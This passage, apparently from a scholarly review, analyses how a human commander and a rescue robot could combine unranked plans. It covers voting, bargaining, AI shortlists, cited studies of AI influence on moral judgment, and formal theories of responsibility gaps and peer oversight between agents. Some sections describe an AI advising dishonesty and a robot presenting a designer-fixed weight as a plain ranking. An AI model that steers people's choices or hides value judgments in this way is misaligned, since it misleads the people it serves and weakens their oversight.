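Letting the robot propose another plan after each veto solves both problems in this case, because the commander blocks A and accepts B. But a commander who can keep blocking until her favourite comes up effectively chooses alone, and every round takes time. People may also let too many proposals through, as participants did in Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment when they left the autonomous robot with most of the sensitive decisions it had wrongly kept. The order of moves also matters for responsibility because it affects who could still have prevented the result.

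### Voting

If a human and an agent disagree about whether A or B is better, their votes tie. The team can break the tie by giving votes to other stakeholders, such as the victims' families and the firefighters' union, or to moral theories. It first decides who or what gets a vote, then obtains a ranking from each voter and combines the rankings.

Suppose a third voter is a moral theory that gives priority to treating victims and rescuers equally, and breaks ties in favour of victims. It ranks the plans D, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to D, and D to A. This is the *Condorcet paradox*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Because of this cycle, majority voting fails transitivity, although it meets unanimity, groundedness and independence.

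A points system always gives a transitive ranking. In the *Borda count*, each voter gives a plan one point for every plan ranked below it. With these three voters, each plan gets three points, so all three tie. With only the robot and the commander, B gets three points, A two and D one, so B wins.

Adding options that nobody would choose can reverse that result, because the Borda count violates independence. Suppose the robot adds two slightly worse copies of A to the list, at (0.78, 0.38) and (0.77, 0.37). The robot ranks both copies just below A and above B, while the commander puts them last. A now beats B by six points to five.

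The team could prevent this by removing every plan that both members rank below some other plan. But that would also remove D, leaving A and B tied at one point each. B won the original vote only because the commander put D between B and A, and the robot put D last.

Another problem with voting over moral theories is how to count them. If a second theory with the robot's ranking joins the three voters, A wins with five points to B's four and D's three. Someone has to decide whether two versions of "victims first" count as one theory or two, and whether the robot should vote at all, since engineers set its weight of 0.55 and its vote therefore expresses their judgment.

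### Bargaining

Unlike voting, bargaining accounts for how much each member cares about the result. It measures what each would gain from a plan compared with failing to agree. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. The members fix what will happen if they don't agree, work out each one's gain from every plan, and choose the plan with the highest product of gains. The calculation below assumes that they carry out C if they don't agree.

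| Plan | Robot's gain | Commander's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.0072 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.0112 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0049 |

B wins because the commander gains much more from it than from A, while the robot gains only a little less. A coin toss between A and B would give each member an expected gain of 0.10, for a product of 0.0100, which is lower than B's. Unlike adding up scores, this rule doesn't need the two members' scores to be on the same scale. Doubling the robot's scores would double every product, so B would still win.

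The weak point is again the fallback. If the robot will carry out A unless they agree on something else, any change leaves it worse off, so it has no reason to bargain. A then wins because the robot controls the equipment, which is not a moral reason to choose it. The robot's "gain" is also unclear. The bargain may be a fair compromise between two groups if the gain stands for the victims' interests, but if it is just a number in the software, the commander is giving something up for nobody's benefit.

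Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, report that when people negotiate with computer agents, traits such as altruism and selfishness affect which offers people accept. Agents that took these traits into account did better than agents following standard game-theoretic strategies. They also cite a study in which people trusted computer agents as much as other people in negotiations but treated the agents less fairly. If the robot is bargaining for the victims, the victims may lose out as a result.

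### Argumentation between norms

Stakeholders may prefer to exchange reasons. In *abstract argumentation*, a method from artificial intelligence, they list their arguments and record which arguments attack which others. Endriss and Grandi describe the result as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. A cautious way to evaluate it goes like this:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
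2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the victims' representative argues for A because victims can't rescue themselves, and the union argues for B because the service owes its crews a duty of care. Each argument attacks the other, so the team accepts neither, and the comparison between A and B doesn't change. If someone adds that the service's rules forbid fast entry after a partial collapse, and such a collapse has happened, this new argument attacks the case for A. Nothing attacks it in turn, so the team accepts it, rejects the case for A and accepts the case for B.

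Argumentation is therefore a good way to bring out reasons the team had missed. But the original example is set up so that no fact, law or training narrows the range of weights, so there are no such reasons to find. Designers could break the tie by ranking the norms in advance, for instance by always putting the duty of care first, but that would impose an answer to the question the stakeholders were arguing about.

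Stakeholders can also disagree about which arguments defeat which. Suppose there are three arguments, *x*, *y* and *z*, and three stakeholders:

- One thinks *x* defeats *y* and *y* defeats *z*.
- Another thinks *y* defeats *z* and *z* defeats *x*.
- The third thinks *z* defeats *x* and *x* defeats *y*.

Each stakeholder's view leaves one argument undefeated. But two of the three stakeholders support each attack, so a majority vote accepts all three attacks. These form a cycle in which every argument is under attack, so the procedure accepts none of them. This is the Condorcet paradox again, now in the stakeholders' reasons rather than their rankings.

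### Agent shortlists

An agent can do the work that doesn't depend on disputed values and leave the rest to people. It generates the options, removes those that are worse on every acceptable view, and shows people the remaining options and their consequences. In the rescue example, the robot would remove D because both members prefer B to D, and the commander, who has the final say, would choose B from the remaining two.

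The best worked example is the study of American liver allocation that Wang uses. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven schemes for deciding who is offered a donor's liver. One scheme divides the country into districts. Several others draw circles around the donor's hospital and give some priority to patients inside the smaller ones. In another, non-emergency patients across the country get a score:

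score = severity of illness − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

When λ is zero, the sickest of these patients comes first, regardless of where they live. As λ rises, livers stay closer to the donor. The researchers produced hundreds of policies by varying settings such as λ, the sizes of the circles and the borders of the districts. They simulated each policy 20 times on patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011, and averaged the results.

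Regional inequality was measured by how much regions differed in how sick patients typically were when they got a liver transplant. A large difference means that people in some regions have to become much sicker before they get a liver. Among policies on the frontier of deaths against regional inequality, switching from one policy to another reduces deaths only by increasing inequality, and vice versa. The simulations couldn't show how many deaths a given reduction in inequality was worth, so policymakers still had to decide that.

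A similar frontier has since helped shape national policy on lung allocation in the United States. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes the researchers' work with the committee that redesigned the policy. The committee had largely agreed on which factors should count, including urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance, and whether the patient is a child or is hard to match. The main disagreement was over how much weight to give each factor. Policymakers had traditionally simulated a few proposals at a time and adjusted them by trial and error. The redesign of kidney allocation took a decade and well over 30 simulated options. The researchers trained a fast model to predict the simulator's results, so committee members could explore trade-offs almost immediately.

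The committee published its proposal for public comment in August 2021, and the new policy took effect on March 9, 2023. The researchers' simulations suggested that it would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, and independent simulations suggested 40%.

The committee chose the weights, but the analysts also influenced the outcome. For distance and for children's priority, the committee's proposal used values that the analysis had marked as critical points on the trade-off curves. Those choices may well have been sensible, but they show how a computed frontier can direct attention to a few of its points. The analysts also decide which outcomes to measure. If nobody records a harm, a policy that avoids it gets no credit for doing so and may be discarded as worse than another.

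### Do shortlists change what people choose?

A shortlist can improve decisions when there is one clear goal. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they tried to stop a wildfire from spreading across a ten-by-ten grid. At each step they chose one burning square to put out. An AI agent scored all the burning squares, and players could choose only from those with scores close to the highest. A single setting controlled how close a score had to be, and so how much choice the players had.

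At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and about 2% better than the AI agent playing alone. The players' own judgment evidently helped them choose among good moves, while the list kept them away from bad ones.

The same method could be harmful when the options are unranked. Straitouri and colleagues rescale the AI's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and a margin of around 0.1 worked well in the game. If the robot rescaled its scores for the three rescue plans this way, A would get 1, B 0.2 and D 0. With a margin of 0.1, the commander would see only A, the plan she likes least. A low score was a good reason to hide a move in the wildfire game, where everyone wanted to save as many trees as possible, but B's low score in the rescue partly reflects the robot's choice of weight. The robot should therefore build its list from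 the whole permissible range of weights, which would keep both A and B.

### Do recommendations change what people choose?

Recommendations leave every option open, but they can still influence the choice, especially when they come with reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's wrong answers. Their study had 165 participants, including a control group that answered without outside influence. The others worked through 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Before answering, they heard from either a group of actors posing as participants or what they believed was an AI system. On 12 of the dilemmas, they heard answers that the researchers had chosen to contradict people's usual judgments.

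When the AI gave one or two sentences of reasons, people conformed to it about as much as to the human group, but they conformed significantly less when it gave only an answer. The "AI" was a set of recordings played by an assistant, so the experiment tested how people react to a machine that seemed to give reasons, not the quality of any real system's arguments.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people seem to have agreed aloud just to fit in. In the two AI groups, less than 3% differed, which suggests that people who followed the AI's reasoning were persuaded by it, at least for the moment.

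Earlier research found similar results. According to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when ChatGPT advised people to sacrifice one person to save five, most said they agreed. In other experiments, people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty.

The commander needs the robot's reasons to make an informed choice, but those reasons may move her from B to A even though her preference for B was just as acceptable. If the robot presents the best case for each plan, it can inform her with less risk of choosing for her.

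People may welcome an agent that challenges their conclusions if it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a parent who cares most about family must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser could share the parent's reasons but reach the opposite conclusion, recommending the promotion because the money will help to care for the children. Another could reach the expected conclusion for a different reason, recommending family time because it leaves the parent free for a better job later. The third matched both the parent's reasons and the expected conclusion.

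Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it in 40% of selections. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They also became more reluctant to use any adviser as its role grew, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

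Park and colleagues measured which adviser people wanted, so their results don't show whether the advice changed anyone's decision. They also inferred the "expected" conclusion from a questionnaire about values, and some participants may have favoured the other option all along. But the pattern makes sense for a human-agent team, because a commander who is still deciding has more use for an opposing argument than for a robot that will act on that argument.

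Discussion can also change the agents' own views. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports experiments in which copies of the same language model discussed moral dilemmas in groups. In all six models tested, groups approved of breaking moral norms for the greater good more after six rounds than a single copy did. Human groups show a similar shift, but the causes seem to differ in most cases.

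A fire service that ran several copies of a model and asked them to agree on a recommendation might therefore get a different answer from the one it got in testing. Recording each model's ranking before the models discuss the case would be safer. The commander could also record her own ranking before she sees the robot's. The team would then know whether its members had agreed from the start or one had persuaded the other.

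## When can an outcome be traced to one member of the team?

A record of each member's ranking can show whether the robot persuaded the commander, but not whether either could have prevented what happened next. Suppose the crew enters under plan A and a firefighter is hurt. Researchers in logic and game theory ask whether any single member could have prevented the injury. They model the decision as a game in which members act, in turn or at the same time, until the game ends.

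### Counterfactual responsibility

Most of this work starts from the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and rejected in 1969. Under this principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's best-known kind of counterexample, a man freely decides to do something that another person would have forced him to do if he had decided against it. He couldn't have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible.

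Formal theories turn the principle into a definition. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, call a member *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if it happens and, at some point along the way, that member had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. When members act in turn, anyone can check this by working backwards from the endings:

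1. Mark every ending in which the outcome doesn't happen.
2. Mark any point where the member moves and at least one move leads to a marked point.
3. Mark any point where someone else moves and every move leads to a marked point.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes. If the outcome happens and the game passed through a marked point, the member is responsible.

This definition is stronger than the principle that people who couldn't have done otherwise aren't responsible, because it also counts everyone who could have prevented the outcome as responsible.

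*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) defines a member as having *passive responsibility* for an outcome if a different strategy would have prevented it, given what the others were actually doing. This definition does not require a strategy that would have worked whatever the others did.

### A team of two

Suppose the roof starts to sag and the crew will turn back only if both the robot and the commander say "stop". If either does not, the crew goes in and a firefighter is hurt. The table shows who is responsible under each definition.

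| Robot | Commander | Result | Whatever the other does, both speak at once | Whatever the other does, robot speaks first | Other's choice fixed, both speak at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | Harm | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Go | Stop | Harm | Nobody | Nobody | Robot |
| Stop | Go | Harm | Nobody | Commander | Commander |
| Stop | Stop | No harm | – | – | – |

When both say "go", neither could have prevented the harm alone, so no single member is responsible under either definition. A harmful outcome like this is called a *responsibility gap*. Each member is in much the same position as the man in Frankfurt's counterexample, because the other's "go" would have sent the crew in anyway.

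Speaking in turn makes the gap smaller. Once the robot has said "stop", the commander knows that her answer decides the result, so she is responsible if she says "go". But if the robot says "go" first, she can't change the result. The robot couldn't have guaranteed safety either, because she might have said "go" even if it had said "stop".

American clemency procedures have the same structure. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses the example of Barry Beach, a Montana prisoner convicted of murder who could be freed only if a state board recommended clemency and the governor then granted it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for Beach staying in prison. If the governor had to decide first, the roles would be reversed.

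Holding the other's choice fixed gives a more natural answer when one member says "go" and the other says "stop", but it requires knowing what everyone would have done, including at points the game never reached. If the robot says "go" first, its responsibility depends on what the commander would have said after a "stop". Parker and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement, particularly when some members are human. They mainly use the definition to help an agent predict its responsibility before it acts, when it can consider every strategy the others might follow.

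### Three factories and three lakes

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) adapts an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Three factories must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two loads go into the same lake, its fish die.

If the factories choose at the same time, none is ever responsible for killing fish, because whatever one factory does, the other two can both dump into their shared lake. If they choose in numerical order, and each knows the earlier choices, the results are as follows.

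| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Fish die | Factory 3 |
| A | B | C | Fish survive | – |
| A | C | A or C | Fish die | Nobody |
| B | B | A or C | Fish die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | Fish survive | – |
| B | C | C | Fish die | Factory 3 |

Fish die in six of the eight possible cases. Factory 3 is responsible in two of them, and the other four are gaps.

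Holding the others' choices fixed gives a very different result. The lakes and factories form a ring, so each factory in effect dumps clockwise or anticlockwise, and the fish survive only if all three choose the same direction. Whenever fish die, exactly one factory chose differently from the other two and could have saved the fish by switching. Under this definition, that factory alone is responsible, even when all three choose at the same time. But it then had no way of knowing which direction the others would choose, so this seems a poor reason to blame it.

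Changing who controls the factories can also close the gap. If one company runs factories 2 and 3, it can see what factory 1 has done and send its own loads to the two remaining lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company doesn't help, because factory 3 can still ruin any plan that company makes.

### When can a team avoid gaps?

Naumov and Tao study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps, though members may act simultaneously within a step. They prove that every possible result has a member who is responsible for it if and only if the procedure is an *elected dictatorship*. This means that, however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where one member could guarantee either a yes or a no.

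The dictator need not use this power. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, because the dean could have decided the other way. A commander who could choose between two plans but lets several agents vote on them is in the same position as the dean.

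One direction of the proof is easy, because a dictator could always have prevented the actual result. For the other direction, suppose some course of events has no dictator at any point. Somebody must be responsible for its result, so at least one member could guarantee a result at some point. Suppose that at the first such point, a member could guarantee a yes. She can't also guarantee a no, or she would be a dictator. Nobody else can guarantee a no either, since two members can't both be able to guarantee opposite results. From this point, the decision can continue to a yes without anyone ever being able to guarantee a no. Anyone responsible for that yes must therefore have been able to guarantee a no earlier, but nobody could guarantee any result before this point, so nobody would be responsible for it.

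The result is less restrictive if a team cares only about one kind of outcome. Suppose the crew enters only if both the robot and the commander say "go". Either of them can prevent the entry, so both are responsible if it injures a firefighter. But if both say "stop" and a victim dies inside, nobody is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed the entry. American Minuteman II missiles have a similar rule. After the president orders a launch, two officers have to turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. All three people are responsible for a launch, and none is responsible for a failure to launch. When both entering and staying out can lead to a death, as in the rescue, a veto ensures that someone is responsible only for deaths caused by entering.

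The theorem doesn't extend to three or more outcomes. Suppose the robot shortlists two of the plans A, B and D, and the commander chooses one of those two. She can always avoid any particular plan, so she is responsible for whichever plan the team carries out. But neither member can guarantee whichever of the three plans they prefer, so there is no dictator.

It also doesn't hold when members lack information. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who loses by drawing the shorter of two straws. He could have won by drawing the other, but he didn't know which was long, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing. They therefore hold a member responsible only if the member also knew how to prevent the outcome. An elected dictator who knows how to bring about either result is still enough to avoid gaps, but isn't always necessary. A weaker kind of dictator is necessary, one who knows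 how to bring about one result and has some action that would bring about the other.

### Why does responsibility spread?

In the shortlist example, the robot could also have prevented the chosen plan by leaving it off the list, so both members are responsible. Researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) regard diffusion as usually undesirable because it lets each party blame the others. They study decisions with at least two possible outcomes, in which members act one at a time and everyone sees the earlier moves.

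They prove that any such procedure without diffusion of responsibility is an elected dictatorship. With only two members, one must be a dictator from the start. So if a human and an agent take turns and each has real influence, both will be responsible for at least one possible outcome.

The proof first reduces a procedure to the smallest one that leaves everyone's powers unchanged. Suppose two branches of this procedure offer different outcomes, and only one of them can lead to plan A. Whoever chose that branch could have prevented A. The last member to move, who chose A over something else, could also have prevented it. If these are two different members, both are responsible for A. To avoid this diffusion of responsibility, the procedure must let every last mover choose among all the outcomes, which makes that member a dictator.

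With two members, the procedure then becomes a race to be first to become a dictator, someone who can choose any outcome. In a finite game of this kind, one of the two can always force a win, and so has a dictator's power from the start.

Diffusion of responsibility can occur even in a dictatorship. The United States Congress can block a bill by rejecting it, or pass one by overriding the president's veto, so it is a dictator in this simplified model. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

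The order of moves can also determine how many people are responsible. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), a dance team of one woman and two men has to send a man and a woman in matching colours. If all three choose costumes simultaneously and neither man matches the woman, there is a responsibility gap, meaning no one is responsible. If the woman chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, only she is responsible.

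Checking a large team's rules for gaps and diffusion can be hard. To rule out gaps, a designer has to show that in every harmful course of events, some member could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm however later members responded. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Π₃ when a logical formula describes the rules and each member acts once. Checking for diffusion is complete for the lower class Π₂, and so, surprisingly, is checking for both at once. Researchers believe that problems this hard have no efficient general solution. A team of two has so few possible courses of events that designers can list them all.

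### Higher-order responsibility

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for that gap in responsibility. Suppose a conference paper gets no review. If its assigned reviewer never wrote one, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible for the missing review itself, but the chair is responsible for the gap. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call the chair's kind of responsibility *second-order responsibility*, building on an idea introduced by Shi.

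In the team of two, suppose again that the crew turns back only if both say "stop". If the robot speaks first and says "go", it is second-order responsible, because saying "stop" would have guaranteed that any harm could be traced to the commander. In the lake example, factory 2 is second-order responsible for all four gaps, because it could always have left factory 3 with a way to save the fish.

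A second-order gap can remain, and someone may then be third-order responsible for it, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* members each act once, in a fixed order, and harm was avoidable at the start, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower. Because harm was avoidable, some series of actions avoids it. If everyone except the last member has followed that series, the last member can still prevent the harm and is responsible for not doing so. The member before could have followed the series too, which would have guaranteed that any harm had a responsible member, and so is responsible at the second order if there is a gap. The same reasoning applies to each earlier member, back to the first. Shi's earlier result allows members to act more than once, but may need much higher orders.

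This doesn't help when the robot and the commander speak at the same time. Neither can guarantee that somebody will be responsible, so the gap remains at every order. Responsibility could instead fall on the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. When both say "go", that group is the whole team, so each member can again blame the other.

Shi also defines responsibility for *seeing to* an outcome. A member sees to an outcome if she can guarantee it from the start, keeps that power throughout and makes the move that rules out the last alternative. If the crew turns back only when both say "stop", a robot that says "go" first meets these conditions. Factory 2 also meets them in all four gaps. This seems a better reason to hold them responsible for the harm than second-order responsibility, which strictly concerns only the gap. But Shi shows that counterfactual responsibility and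 responsibility for seeing to an outcome can together still leave gaps in other games. Higher-order responsibility closes these gaps if the order is high enough.

### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov treat shared responsibility as an advantage. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* members are counterfactually responsible, meaning that each had a chance to prevent the harm regardless of what the others did. With *k* = 2, one faulty or malicious agent can't cause harm unless another fails to stop it.

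In the main example, six factories take turns dumping pollutant into lakes. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump into it. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it alone is responsible for any harm. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either can protect the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can then add at most two more to any lake. So if fish die, both agents are responsible, since either could have prevented it.

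Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. They rank each decision point by how many mistakes still separate it from harm, so harmful endings have rank 0. A move can lower the rank by at most 1, and at every decision point at least one move doesn't lower it. If the starting rank is at least *k*, agent 1 can control all points of rank 1, agent 2 all points of rank 2, and so on up to *k*. A decision can end in harm only by dropping through each of these ranks, so each agent must have made a move that lowered the rank when it could have avoided doing so.

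They also give an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the map of decision points, but the map can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The method can't help if the crew turns back only when both members say "stop", because a single "go" is then enough to cause harm. If the crew instead enters only when both say "go", the team has 2-oversight against harmful entries.

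The theorem concerns what agents are able to do, not how likely they are to do it. Two copies of the same model might misread the same sensor and both approve an entry that either could have stopped. Designers who want protection against errors also need agents that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

### When every action harms someone

Mohsen and Naumov count the death of fish in any lake as harm. If they counted only deaths in lake B, factory 1 would be responsible whenever it contributed to them, because it could always have protected lake B by using lake A, even if that killed the fish in A.

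Harm can't be defined so conveniently in the rescue example. Suppose plan A will injure a firefighter, plan B will injure a victim, and the commander decides alone. Whichever plan she chooses, she is responsible for that particular person's injury, because the other plan would have prevented it. But she isn't responsible for the fact that *somebody* was injured, because she couldn't have prevented that. Whether she is responsible therefore depends on how one describes the outcome, and none of the definitions so far settles which description is right.

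*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) develops a logic for such choices. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if each available action guarantees that a particular one of them will be true, and no smaller set of the statements has this property. The second condition excludes irrelevant harms. In the paper's simplest example, going left kills Alice and going right kills Bob, so the agent faces a dilemma between the two deaths.

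If Naumov and Yew add a third action that leaves it to chance whether Alice or Bob dies, the dilemma disappears, because the agent no longer has to decide consciously whom to kill. But the agent is still to blame for the same things as before. If Alice dies, going right would have saved her, whether the agent went left or chose the random action. Naumov and Yew use this pair of cases to prove that no combination of statements about blame can express what a dilemma is. Similarly, a commander who draws lots between A and B may avoid a conscious choice, but she is still counterfactually responsible for the injury that follows.

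The logic also allows limits on what an agent will sacrifice, and one agent's limit can change another's dilemma. Naumov and Yew describe two self-driving cars heading towards four pedestrians. One can swerve into a bus, killing its own passengers and some people on the bus. If that car's maker forbids it to sacrifice its passengers, the second car no longer has to consider that collision, so it faces fewer possible harms. Similarly, a robot that will not enter anywhere above a certain temperature changes its commander's options.

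These limits restrict an agent's actions but don't rank the remaining harms. The logic would describe a commander's dilemma the same way whether A and B were unranked, equal or clearly ranked. A theory must also compare the outcomes to determine whether she has a good reason for what she did.

Parker and colleagues come closest to tracing an outcome to one member with their account of *excuses*. In their example, a cleaning robot in a shopping centre can follow either of two strategies, each of which completes two tasks or none, depending on what a customer does. If the robot's choice turns out badly, it has an excuse, because the same choice would have turned out better if the customer had acted differently. A member has *inexcusable* responsibility only if some other strategy would have done at least as well whatever the others did and would have avoided the violation. Parker and colleagues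 prove that an agent minimises its anticipated inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates the one it follows.

They also require a statement of responsibility to include any compensating benefit. The commander who chose A would be responsible for "the firefighter was hurt and the victim was not", which describes her choice better than the injury alone. But their method always ranks or ties two outcomes. It sorts values into priority levels and counts how many values each outcome satisfies, starting from the top level. If the safety of the crew and the victims has the same priority, A and B tie, and one extra satisfied value, however minor, breaks the tie. The method therefore treats the plans as equal and would fail the small improvement test.

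A natural extension would let the commander offer a permissible weight as her excuse. If she chose plan A and someone says she should have chosen B, she can reply that A scores higher when survival has a weight of 0.6. She would have no such excuse for choosing plan C, which scores lower than A and B at every permissible weight. She could defend plan D against A and against B, but only by using a different weight for each. A fire service that considers only E-admissible plans acceptable should therefore ask her to answer every objection with the same weight.

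### Knowledge, intention and artificial agents

A person can have the power to prevent a harm without being at fault for it. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver, an uncle of one of them, who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. In their model, the uncle is counterfactually responsible for the collision because he could have avoided it by driving on. The lorry driver isn't, because he could not have prevented it at that moment. Most people would want to know whether the lorry had been following too closely, but the model starts too late to include that.

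The basic definition also leaves out what members know. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes an account with two kinds of responsibility for past events. One requires only that a group had the power to avoid the event, while the other also requires that the group was aware of this power. In the rescue, a commander who could have overridden the robot but didn't know that A and B were unranked would have had the power to choose B, but might have seen no reason to use it.

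If three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat and all vote to kill it, none of them could have saved it alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death. Yet most people would hold all three responsible. Mohsen and Naumov discuss a *best-effort* definition that gives this result, because each person could have voted to spare the cat, which was the most any of them could do to save it. The definition applies only when everyone acts once and at the same time. It also doesn't take intentions into account, so someone who voted to kill the cat by mistake is as responsible as someone who wanted it dead.

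These theories treat people and machines alike. Naumov and Tao distinguish between gaps caused by a procedure's design and gaps that arise because an agent, such as a child or an AI system, lacks moral agency. A procedure without the first kind of gap can still have the second, because the one member it identifies as responsible could be the robot. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, legal and moral responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Responsibility for two AI agents that oversee each other might then fall on the same company.

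## Who deserves blame when no option was better?

Suppose the commander chooses plan A and a firefighter suffers serious burns that plan B would have prevented. Anyone who blames her for choosing A has to say that she should have chosen B, but B was no better. If she had chosen B and a victim had died, the victim's family could have said, with just as little support, that she should have chosen A.

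This defence covers only the choice between A and B. People may still have done something wrong before the choice, while making it or afterwards.

### Faults around the choice

One way to find such faults is to ask whether a complaint would still apply if the team had taken the other plan. This test rules out "You should have taken B" but leaves complaints about the following faults.

| Fault | Example | Who may deserve blame |
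|---|---|---|
| Not noticing that the choice was hard | The robot has a fixed weight of 0.55 and reports that A is simply better | The designers, and perhaps the service that bought it |
| Deciding carelessly | The commander names a plan without looking at the scores | The commander |
| Causing the dilemma | The service let a ladder truck break down that would have allowed a plan scoring (0.8, 0.8) | The service |
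| Not explaining or making amends | The service tells the burned firefighter that A was the better plan and offers her no help | The service |

If the robot had reported that A and B were unranked, the commander might have chosen B, in which case the firefighter would not have been burned. That doesn't make A the wrong plan. The designers were at fault for taking a decision away from the commander without telling her, and would have been at fault even if no one had been hurt.

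A commander who names plan A without looking at the scores is careless, but by luck she has chosen a plan that a careful commander might also have chosen. The service has good reason to retrain her, but it is hard to blame her for the burns. She would not have this defence if she had named plan C, which no permissible weight supports. Similarly, a commander who chooses A because her brother is in the building has a bad reason, but the plan is still acceptable.

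A fire service deserves blame for causing a dilemma only if its earlier decision was indefensible, such as neglecting a truck it already owned. Almost any service could have avoided almost any hard choice by spending more beforehand, but its budget is limited, and it may have had no clearly better option when choosing between a second ladder truck and better training.

### What remains after a permissible choice

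Philosophers use the term *moral residue* for the regret or duty that remains even though someone has done nothing wrong. Bernard Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*, because it depends on having been the one who did it.

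Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from moral residue. They argue that if a person would rightly feel guilty whichever option she took, she must do wrong whichever she takes. Their opponents reply that only regret is fitting, and that regret doesn't imply wrongdoing. The second view seems right for the commander. She can wish that nobody had been burned, and visit the firefighter in hospital, without believing that she should have chosen B.

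Her regret may still differ from the regret that follows an easy choice. When one plan is clearly better, its gains make up for its losses. Plan A gave up 0.4 of rescuer safety for 0.4 of victim survival. The commander can tell the firefighter that the gain was no smaller than the loss, but nobody can say that it was greater.

A duty can remain as well as a feeling. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He acts permissibly, but he owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, a fire service that traded a firefighter's safety for someone else's survival owes her medical care, support, and an honest account of why the team chose plan A. That account should include the fact that neither plan was better, which people may be tempted to leave out once they know the outcome.

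Engineering disasters raise the same issue on a larger scale. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) objects to the usual practice of assigning full responsibility for disasters like the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to particular people or companies. Many people contribute to such events, and nobody fully controls the technology or knows what it will do. Coeckelbergh uses Søren Kierkegaard's idea of tragedy to describe what people experience when they are caught up in a disaster they did not fully control.

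Danaher says people may cope with a tragic choice by persuading themselves that it isn't tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it themselves and living with the psychological consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the burden. Danaher thinks passing it to a machine reduces the burden, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

This argument is strongest when the options are unranked and everyone has acted carefully. Blame for the choice would be misplaced anyway, so a commander loses little by being spared it. The argument is much weaker when someone is at fault for something other than the choice itself. If the robot's designers hid a value judgment in a fixed weight, they should not be able to use a gap meant to relieve people who face tragedy to escape blame. Even when a machine decides, somebody still has a duty to explain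 the decision and compensate for the harm.

### Do learning machines leave nobody to blame?

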